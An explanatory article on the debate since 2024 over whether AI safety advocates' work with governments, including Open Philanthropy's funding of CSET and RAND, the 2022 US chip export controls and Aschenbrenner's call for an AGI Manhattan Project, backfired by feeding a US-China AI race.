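# Did AI safety advocates' work with governments backfire? The debate since 2024

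## What AI safety advocates sought from governments before 2024

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, advocates and forum writers who worry mainly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. From about 2019, people in this network briefed officials, paid for policy staff, drafted rules and helped governments set up public bodies that test AI models. Since 2024, they and their critics have argued over whether this work backfired by making the danger greater than if the advocates had stayed away. Critics say the advocates taught states that AI was a decisive source of power, and so strengthened military programmes and the rivalry between the United States and China. Defenders answer that states would have taken up AI anyway, and that the advocates left useful institutions behind.

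### The community and its funders

Many of the community's members came from two overlapping movements, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalists gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essays, which were about clear thinking and the danger of machines more intelligent than people, and around his organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and calculation, how money and careers can do the most good, and many of them came to rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. The community has no common policy on China or the state. Landau-Taylor (2025), who has known the rationalists for over a decade, notes in a hostile essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, that some members support strong export controls to preserve a Western lead, while others want conciliation and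 a treaty with international monitoring. Some members may therefore have asked for an outcome that others regard as a disaster.

AI safety advocates hold a range of opinions, but most of the funding for their policy work has come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

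In an early attempt to influence AI, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. According to Landau-Taylor, the rationalist donor Jaan Tallinn was a critical early investor in DeepMind, and Yudkowsky's arguments and a conference on AI safety inspired OpenAI's founders. On this account, the people who feared the technology helped to start the companies that built it, and some of them have since said that they regret it. By 2022 leading members of the AI safety community had begun to criticise the laboratories in public.

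The turn to governments began before the disappointment with the companies, so that disappointment cannot fully explain it. Open Philanthropy explained in 2019 that if AI research kept advancing, it expected demands for government action to become more frequent, and that a single funding decision or regulation could greatly change the technology's benefits and risks. It thought officials would need good advice before then, and that few people in Washington could give it.

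### The channels, 2019 to 2023

The largest grant created the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy announced the grant, $55 million over five years, in February 2019 (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Two more grants followed in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, and CSET reported total funding of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

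Open Philanthropy funded CSET in the hope of nearly the opposite of what critics later charged. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its public account of the grant, it complained that national security officials were often too preoccupied with technological superiority. It argued that superiority does not prevent accidents or "emergent effects", harms such as an arms race that arise from a whole system rather than any single part, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make both much worse. It hoped that officials who had absorbed these concerns would handle AI more carefully. CSET nonetheless set out to serve the national security community's existing priorities. One of its first goals was to assess technology in the countries that interested US policymakers, and its lead analyst had been the CIA's main specialist on Chinese science and technology.

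Matheny moved to the White House in March 2021, where he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces the appointment through Freedom of Information Act records and links Buchanan to the chip export controls of October 2022. Matheny then became head of RAND, a think tank with long ties to the US military, and Open Philanthropy gave him money to spend at his discretion. The first grant, of $5.5 million in April 2023, paid for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, which Open Philanthropy hoped would give policymakers the information "to make wise decisions". It gave another $10 million for biosecurity in May, and in October the $10.5 million that critics cite most often. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Matheny divided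 the October money among the training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy filed this grant under its work on risks from advanced AI, but did not explain in its short note how China studies would lower those risks.

A third channel was placing people inside government. Open Philanthropy spent $2,869,940 on a 2022 class of technology policy fellows, who became the first cohort of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and helps them find posts, usually for one or two years, in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes the aim as building a pipeline of technically able public servants. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network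 of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) brought the programme to wide notice. By then, Horizon fellows worked for three senators whom the majority leader had put in charge of AI legislation, and current or former fellows were at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

Horizon's aims are disputed. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not select people for their views on long-term AI risk. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 under which the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but would also value ideological diversity and require no particular worldview. The two accounts are compatible if the founders expected technically informed staff to come to take the risks seriously without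 instruction. The programme was still recruiting for its 2027 class in the summer of 2026.

Advocates also tried to persuade the public. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy some months earlier, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such fears. Their director, Dan Hendrycks, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". However, officials could take the comparison with nuclear war as a reason to build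 up AI capabilities as well as a reason to seek treaties, since states had responded to nuclear weapons in both ways.

The advocates' most substantial success in Washington came on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Some had wanted more. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, had sketched a licensing scheme to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Congress passed no such law. The order was more modest, requiring companies training the largest models to report that work and their safety tests to the government. RAND staff contributed to the order, but how much is disputed. A critical letter from the Senate Commerce Committee cites Politico's reporting that they supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, on safety and security.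 According to the same letter, a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Two days after the signing, Britain opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the summit aimed to consider the risks of the most advanced AI and discuss how countries could reduce them through coordinated action. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration that recognised those risks. Advocates hoped for something firmer. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, looked forward to international agreements "with teeth". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the summit's second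 day on how governments and developers would work together, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten technology companies. China, which had agreed to the declaration, is not on that list. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes that week, government bodies to test advanced models.

### Warnings given in advance

Several people had foreseen that talk of a supremely powerful technology might encourage others to build it. Landau-Taylor recalls that in 2013, as the rationalists' campaign to raise awareness was taking off, he asked a couple of their leaders, including the head of MIRI at the time, why they expected it to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He writes that both knew the arms race argument and accepted that making things worse was entirely plausible, but that neither argued the benefits would outweigh the harm.

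He published this recollection in a 2025 essay arguing that the movement had failed, and he cites no record of the conversations. The conversations also concerned awareness in general, and took place years before any grant programme in Washington. His account is more credible because he admits that he and others had imagined a race against foreign projects on the scale of the space race, when what came first was commercial competition among American companies.

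In its written account of the CSET grant, Open Philanthropy worried that heavy government involvement in AI could be premature and harmful, and that the new centre might bring this about by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. It went ahead because it trusted CSET to communicate carefully, but said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left about two years later, and Open Philanthropy made the larger of its 2021 grants to CSET in August, when he was already at the White House.

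Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, gave the fullest warning from inside the community in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), which tells the stories of two men who feared nuclear weapons but helped to multiply them. The physicist Leo Szilárd conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939, afraid that Germany would build a bomb first, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to act. German physicists and the armaments minister thought a bomb would take three or four years and come too late for the war. Partly for that reason, Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, but the American project continued. Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND in the late 1950s, when secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles within a few years. A new estimate in 1961 put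 the number at four, compared with about forty American ones.

Belfield feared that people working on AI safety would repeat the mistake. Convinced that China was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, they might call for an American crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He put that scale at roughly $84 billion a year in modern terms. If China was not racing, the programme would mainly make a dangerous technology arrive sooner. He advised his readers to check that a race existed, to distrust demands for secrecy, and to remember that governments could not run such a programme without experts. He did not object to working with governments in itself, and he praised CSET for tempering some of Washington's talk of an AI race by bringing facts into it.

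Readers objected that Belfield had picked two cases that suited his lesson. Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals, as when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. One reader asked what would have happened if the fears about Hitler had been correct, and thought the physicists had made the right choice given what they knew. Belfield accepted much of this and replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale and was making no claim about how often mistaken races occur.

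### Four kinds of backfire

The later dispute mixes together several ways engagement could do harm. One is *persuasion*, in which advocates convince states that AI is decisive, and the states pursue it for that reason. A commenter on Belfield's essay offered Japan's biological weapons programme as a precedent. Japan supposedly began the programme after Westerners wrote about the dangers of germ warfare and the need to ban it, because Japanese officials took the writing as a sign that Western programmes already existed.

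A second kind, *instrument*, doesn't require anyone to change their mind, because the policy that advocates win is itself a competitive act. For example, a government might block sales of advanced chips to a rival to keep dangerous systems away from reckless actors. The rival may see this as an attack on its economy and invest heavily in its own chip industry. Critics make this argument against the 2022 export controls.

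*Cover* is the use of safety language to ease military adoption. A defence ministry that has hesitated to deploy an AI targeting system might go ahead once a public institute has tested the model for reliability, even though the test did not cover whether the ministry should use such a system at all.

*Backlash* occurs when advocacy provokes officials into opposing safety measures they might otherwise have tolerated. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, an opponent of Biden's AI policy, wrote to federal agencies about AI fellows whose salaries were paid from outside government. He argued that large technology companies were using the fellows to steer the policy from within. The fellowship programme was meant to improve policy, but it gave Cruz a reason to attack Biden's.

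### The comparison with what would have happened otherwise

None of these examples shows a backfire by itself. Showing one also requires an estimate of what would have happened if the advocates had stayed away from governments. If a ministry would have bought the same targeting system without any talk of safety, the political cover from that talk made no difference. If Cruz would have opposed Biden's AI policy anyway, the fellows gave him an argument but changed little else.

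The comparison is hardest for persuasion, because many others were persuading the same officials. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and attributes much of their spread to technology and defence companies. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the publication has a reason to place the blame elsewhere.) Other donors also paid for staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) describes how the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, indirectly covered salaries in the White House science office. The influences also overlapped. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and Matheny served on it while he was running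 CSET.

Even the historical cases leave room for doubt. Belfield thought it plausible that the scientists' advocacy brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade. But by his own timeline, Roosevelt didn't approve the atomic programme until October 1941, more than two years after the letter. The Gaither Report, which warned of the missile gap, came out a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which could have alarmed Washington on its own.

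Much of the evidence on AI policy cannot settle such questions. Forum posts come from people who chose to write, often years after the events and for readers who knew them. Memoirists may take their own influence for granted. Belfield relied heavily on the memoir of Ellsberg, who calls his work the greatest mistake of his life and so assumes that it made a difference. Advocates and critics also both have an incentive to exaggerate the advocates' influence, because advocates have to show their funders results, and the argument of critics who allege that a network captured Washington depends on the network being powerful.

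Press reports are better evidence of funding, jobs and meetings than of effects. Most of the critics whom Bordelon quoted in 2023 feared that the network would distract Congress from present harms or entrench the leading AI companies, so his article contains little about whether the fellows made anyone more eager for a race with China. A spokesperson for the House Science Committee told him that its fellow worked to advance the committee's priorities, among them "promoting innovation and American competitiveness". This could mean that a safety programme was helping the race, or that the committee would have had the same priorities without the fellow. It is equally hard to tell why Representative Ted Lieu changed his position. He had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI and favoured regulation, but by 2024 he wanted evidence of a specific threat before he would legislate. *In DC, a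 new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports his remarks alongside a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta. He may have reacted against the warnings, listened to the companies, or found the case too vague.

Government records that the Washington Examiner obtained show that Matheny used a personnel law to bring Buchanan into the White House, and they identify who paid his salary. The newspaper concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, and the hiring papers don't show what the White House would have done with someone else in the post.

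## The 2022 chip export controls and the charge that they fed a race

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Several officials who designed the policy had come from CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy had set up three years earlier. Of the decisions in this dispute, the controls have the best-documented links to people the AI safety community had funded, and they are the main test of the *instrument* kind of backfire.

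### What CSET proposed

Chip factories depend on specialised machines that few companies can make. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a paper for CSET and the Brookings Institution, Khan and Flynn (2020) wrote that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan together held over 90% of the market for these machines, and China about 2%. If the three governments blocked sales, Chinese factories could not replace their advanced machines as these wore out. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3% to 0.2%. Democracies would then control the supply of advanced chips and could deny them to the Chinese military and surveillance agencies.

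Under this plan, Khan and Flynn wanted the allies to keep exporting chips to other Chinese customers for peaceful commercial use, because buyers who lost access to foreign chips would turn to domestic factories. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* similarly recommended a bar on advanced equipment but only targeted limits on chips. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* also proposed keeping China dependent on imported chips, by controlling the photolithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon.

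Jason Matheny, CSET's director, took the equipment proposal to the House Budget Committee in September 2020. The proposal takes up one sentence near the end of his testimony (Matheny 2020, in *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*), after longer passages on immigration, alliances and federal research. He also told the committee that imitating China was not a winning strategy.

Others besides CSET also pressed for controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the legal tools to the first Trump administration. In 2019 the administration put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying a company without a licence. The listing did little damage because suppliers could ship from outside the United States, so in 2020 the administration invoked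 the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced lithography machines. Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Considering New Semiconductor Export Controls* (2020) shows that Congress was considering further measures by October of that year.

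The National Security Commission on AI, on which Matheny sat, recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report and wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in microelectronics. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China that the analysts had found a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that Trump's officials had shown the government had the legal means to use it.

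### From the think tank to the rule

By 2021 McGuire and at least four people from CSET (Matheny, Ben Buchanan, Saif Khan and Tarun Chhabra) had joined the Biden administration, working in the National Security Council and the White House science office. According to The Wire China, they were told as early as the presidential transition to start on equipment controls, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. Their superiors therefore wanted this kind of policy from the beginning, though CSET's publications may have helped persuade them.

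The officials then extended the plan to AI chips themselves, going beyond CSET's 2020 recommendations. Doug O'Laughlin, a semiconductor analyst, told The Wire China that the United States' refusal to sell AI chips to China at all was one of the biggest surprises. Former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect who won the cooperation of several departments. One former Commerce official said the team had stretched existing law as far as it could go, which suggests that other staff might have produced a narrower rule.

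The Washington Examiner cites the news outlet Semafor as giving Buchanan similar credit. Buchanan told the Examiner that throughout his career he had tried both to keep America ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He said he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. For him, at least, national leadership and safety were parts of one mission, so it may be a mistake to ask which was the real motive.

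Events also affected the timing of the controls. Biden had approved them by early 2022, but negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands were slow, and Nvidia was preparing full production of its H100, then its most powerful chip. In August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with military exercises, firing missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official said the exercises had "clarified" the need to act quickly. That month the administration told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell China the H100 and the older A100. In September Sullivan said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", which was more than the commission had asked for.

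The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covers chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and requires Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce certain advanced chips. It sets a presumption of denial for most licence applications. In explaining the rule, the bureau cited China's use of advanced computing for military planning, autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons design and the surveillance of its citizens. It did not mention the danger that an AI system might escape human control, even if some officials supported the controls for that reason.

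Critics have attributed more influence to CSET. In Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis wrote that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, had been "key players" in the decision. He went further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), writing that the controls gave every indication of careful direction by CSET. The later interviews support the 2023 claim as it applies to CSET's former staff. Davis inferred the 2024 claim from what these people had published and the posts they later held. Neither the interviews nor the hiring records show that CSET directed the controls, and its papers had advised against cutting off commercial chip sales.

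Some new limits on equipment would probably have come even without CSET, given what Trump's officials had already done and what the commission was recommending. The near-total ban on AI chips is harder to credit to anyone outside the small group in the White House. If the community's money was decisive, it was probably more because it paid for the training and jobs of people who later held the right posts than because of the advice in the papers it funded.

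### Whether controls count as racing

In November 2024, after a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether they shared the blame. One commenter argued that the export controls were a declaration of hostility and forced the United States and China to decouple. In this view, countries whose economies depend on each other would lose a great deal by racing. Once they separate, they have less to lose and more to gain, so the controls make a race more attractive to both. The commenter concluded that people in AI policy who backed the controls must find an arms race acceptable.

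Another commenter had thought at the time that the controls would probably worsen the race, and was also troubled that members of the community celebrated them as a great success. The celebration was one reason the commenter expected the community's future AI policy work to do more harm than good, though a bigger reason was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor.

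Defenders replied that CSET under Matheny had been known for calming American fears about China, and its early work supports this. In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, an American Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. In CSET's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated with low to moderate confidence that public investment in AI research and development had been a few billion dollars in 2018. They were more confident in ruling out tens of billions a year. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* compares the two estimates. They don't cover quite the same spending, but the CSET paper did weaken a common argument for a crash programme.

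A later CSET report, covered in South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*, was less reassuring. It found that the Chinese military might be spending more on AI than the US military. The early spending estimate shows that CSET did not simply promote fear of China, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the controls that its former staff went on to write.

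The defenders also argued that export controls slow China without speeding up the United States, and so differ from a race in which both sides build faster. This is true of the controls' direct effect. A country with a longer lead could also slow down to test its systems more carefully and still stay ahead. But Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead and did not present it as time for safety work. A safety case for the controls would have needed some plan for using the extra time, and the published rule contains none.

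This disagreement rests on another about what a Chinese lead would mean. Some participants in the forum debate thought that many supporters of the controls saw advanced AI serving the Chinese government as about as bad as AI that nobody controls. Someone with that view might accept even a considerable risk of accidents to stay ahead. Someone who expects most lives in a Chinese-led future to be decent would accept far less risk, and would find it hard to justify encouraging a race even mildly.

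The controls harmed relations between the United States and China, which responded by limiting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the American policy for a self-fulfilling arms race and argues that no international safety regime can work without the Chinese government and companies that the policy shuts out. It traces part of the policy to "compute governance", the idea, developed among AI safety researchers, that limiting access to computing hardware could prevent the misuse of AI. On this account, a general concern about misuse became a policy aimed at China in 2021 and 2022.

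Relations between the United States and China were already bad before the rule, however. Helen Toner, a founder of CSET and its interim executive director, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that almost all talks between the two governments had stopped for a time after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, two months before the rule. The controls did not rule out contact, and the two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent people who specialized in dealing with Americans and knew almost nothing about AI. The controls may well have given Beijing less reason to treat contact as a priority.

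### Controls on equipment and controls on chips

Toner defends controls on chipmaking equipment but doubts the controls on chips. She told Wiblin that the original case was for controlling the equipment, because it is a true chokepoint that could slow China's domestic industry. She thinks policymakers then mistakenly shifted their attention to the chips, implemented the equipment controls badly, and never settled what the controls were for. Hurting China was one of the few aims Washington could agree on, so officials could support the policy without saying how they would know it was working.

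Her distinction matters because a ban on foreign chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic manufacturers, as Khan and Flynn had warned, while a ban on equipment makes it harder for those manufacturers to meet that demand. If officials enforce the chip ban strictly and the equipment ban loosely, they create a market for Chinese chips and leave China some of the means to supply it. That combination would do the most to produce the independent rival industry that CSET had set out to prevent.

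There is good evidence that the equipment controls were loose. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join in January 2023 but never matched the American restrictions. A person familiar with the American toolmakers' lobbying told The Wire China that the companies' cooperative approach had let them keep doing "a ton of business in China". Ball (2025), a policy analyst who had been a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that large gaps remained. At the same hearing, McGuire (2025), by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, urged Congress to strengthen the equipment controls in testimony titled *Protecting the Foundation*.

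Some people who wanted the United States to win shared the forum commenter's worry about decoupling. In January 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that decoupling was not enough and that America should keep China dependent on its technology. CNAS (2023) described the ability to deny China advanced chips as a growing source of power. The forum commenter valued economic ties because they restrain both sides, whereas CNAS valued them as leverage over China. Both positions imply that a total ban would give up something valuable.

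### Chinese self-sufficiency and DeepSeek

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national semiconductor policy to 2014. Khan and Flynn had already described a plan to spend $150 billion over ten years, and subsidies to SMIC worth more than 40% of its revenue. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) cites a 2017 estimate that China had earmarked $160 billion. It also cites a December 2022 report that Beijing was preparing another round of subsidies and tax credits worth about $150 billion.

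The second package became public two months after the rule, so it may have been a response. But Beijing had been ready to spend about as much before the controls existed, and it had already learned from the sanctions on Huawei and SMIC that relying on American suppliers was risky. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a mixed result in which the restrictions limited access to essential equipment while China intensified its investment in advanced chips. The controls more likely accelerated an existing policy than created a new one. Nobody knows by how much, because nobody can observe what China would have spent without them.

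It also matters whether the controls are supposed to have fed a race to make chips or a race to build AGI. China is plainly competing to make its own chips. But in September 2025 Toner saw little evidence that its leaders expected AGI soon, although a few Chinese companies were betting on it. The Cairo Review essay, though critical, says that officials in Beijing know of the American idea that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the others, but have probably not thought through its implications. If the controls had convinced China's leaders that AGI would decide the future, there should have been clearer signs of it three years later.

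DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became the critics' best-known evidence that the controls had failed. It released V3 in late 2024 and R1 in early 2025, about three months after OpenAI's comparable system, o1. An essay in The Cairo Review argues that these models showed Chinese companies could develop advanced AI despite the restrictions. It adds that even Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission that recommended controls, now more or less admits that they failed.

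DeepSeek's success is good evidence that the early controls leaked, but not that tighter ones would have had no effect. After the first rule, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips, the A800 and H800, which it could sell to China until the Commerce Department banned them in October 2023. Chinese laboratories therefore had a year to buy powerful hardware legally, and companies that had stocked up could keep using it. They also got chips through smuggling.

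Supporters of the controls answered that a shortage of chips was still holding DeepSeek back. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which has lobbied to keep the controls, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Toner told Wiblin that OpenAI had since moved on to stronger models that no Chinese company had matched, and put the gap at about nine months, perhaps more. Clark's company competes with DeepSeek, and Toner leads the centre whose analysis helped produce the controls, so both have reasons to see the controls as useful. The gap is also weak evidence on its own that the controls work, since talent, money and research quality affect it too.

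DeepSeek's models are relevant to whether the controls worked, which is a separate question from whether they backfired. Slowing China considerably might justify some extra hostility, but if the controls fail to do that, the hostility and lost trade have no offsetting benefit, even if the controls do not cause a race. Evidence of leaks therefore weakens the safety case for the policy more than it weakens the claim that the policy was provocative.

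### The loosening under Trump

The Biden administration added further limits on memory chips and equipment in December 2024, and in its last days it issued the "AI diffusion rule", a framework for licensing sales of AI chips worldwide. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to satisfy the earlier limits, and in May it withdrew the diffusion rule. It reversed the H20 ban in August in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The Wire China found that the 2022 controls remained, but that officials had begun to treat export restrictions as leverage in trade negotiations.

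Trump administration officials still spoke of a race when they loosened the rules. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the diffusion rule had to be scrapped to win the race, and the administration's AI plan of July 2025 aimed at global dominance. Supporters of sales argue that Chinese engineers who build on Nvidia's hardware and software will find it hard to switch, so Chinese money will flow into the American industry. CNAS (2025) grants that this argument has some merit. Officials could thus use the same race framing to justify selling chips or withholding them, which weakens the claim that controls were needed to create that framing. It also means that lifting the controls would not by itself end the race.

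Saif Khan, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and was later one of the officials behind the controls, objected in 2025 when Nvidia hoped to sell China a weakened version of its next-generation B300. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, calculated that a B300 at half strength would still outperform the H100. Khan said that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". In 2020 he had wanted chip sales to commercial customers in China to continue, so by 2025 he was defending a stricter policy than the one he had first proposed.

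Ball told The Wire China that the military case for the controls was a "nice lie" that people in Washington had told themselves, since the Chinese army would use AI whether or not Nvidia could sell the H20. He thought the real aim was economic competition. If he is right, the officials who cited national security and the advocates who cited safety were both giving respectable reasons for a commercial contest. But Ball did not design the policy, and the former Biden officials who spoke to The Wire China still defended it on security grounds.

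### How far behind China is

In 2020 Khan and Flynn put China's best chipmaking about five years behind the leaders. Almost five years later, Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) said that the best Chinese chips were still about five years behind the top of the market. These estimates are rough, and one compares chipmaking while the other compares chips, but together they suggest that China had been advancing at about the same pace as the leaders.

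The number of chips matters as much as their quality, because developers can make up for weaker chips by using more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than its companies wanted. Sacks disagreed in August, criticising the Biden rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. Toner sided with the lower estimate, saying China exaggerated its production for strategic reasons. She also called it plainly false that China would supply the Gulf states if America did not.

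By April 2026 there were signs of Chinese progress. In a statement for a House hearing, Oxman (2026) cited a description of one recent Chinese development as shrinking the technological gap with the rest of the world, and said that Huawei was trying to sell AI chips in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Trying to export chips does not show that China has chips to spare, since a government might accept shortages at home to win customers abroad. Large-scale exports would be stronger evidence for Sacks's position and for Khan and Flynn's earlier warning that buyers cut off from American chips would help build an alternative.

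## 2024: "Situational Awareness" and the call for a Manhattan Project for AI

The 2022 export controls aimed to slow China down. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of online essays, that the United States would have to do far more. He predicted that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and wrote that it had to build it before China did (Aschenbrenner 2024). Five months later a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had ties to the AI safety community, and some of its members concluded that they had helped to start an arms race. This is the clearest suspected case of backfire by *persuasion*.

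### Superintelligence, China and "The Project"

Aschenbrenner extrapolated from recent trends to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, models had gone from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student. The computing power used for training was growing about threefold a year, better algorithms were contributing a similar gain, and developers were turning chatbots into agents that could carry out tasks. He expected another jump of the same size over the next four years. Hundreds of millions of such systems could then take over AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less.

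In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, or possibly even months, might be as decisive in war as the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people, against at least 20,000 Iraqi dead. He thought a much shorter lead might be enough with superintelligence because it could compress a century of military research into less than a decade. He expected the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find hidden submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces.

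Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort to build AGI, which he expected once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He did not claim that China was already racing to build it. American companies had bet far more on AGI, and he ranked the best Chinese models with those of second-tier American laboratories. But he thought China could already make chips good enough for the purpose, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought it could steal the algorithms it lacked, because American laboratories guarded them poorly.

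Aschenbrenner also defended the race on grounds of safety. Nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people, and he wanted time to find out. A two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would let a country stop for six months at a dangerous moment. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government worried enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by cheating, and a secret project might overtake everyone else within months. Nuclear reductions in the 1980s were more stable, he argued, because each side kept thousands of warheads and cheating gained little. He therefore thought the United States should offer China a deal only once it was clearly winning. China would then accept safety rules and limits on proliferation in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

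The chapter *The Project* predicts that the US government will run the development of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thought the likely arrangement would resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than simple nationalisation. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought no company could keep out Chinese spies by itself, and he did not want a chief executive to command what amounted to a weapon of mass destruction.

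Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", predicting that the government would step in whether anyone liked it or not. But in the same chapter he also urged officials to start the project sooner, calling it the only sane option and writing that, if it was inevitable, "earlier seems better".

### Amodei's entente

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a much more hopeful essay that was mainly about how much good AI could do. He wrote that he focused on AI's risks because they were the only thing that stood between humanity and a very good future. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI and have "robust military superiority". It would share the benefits of AI with a widening group of countries that supported its efforts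 to promote democracy.

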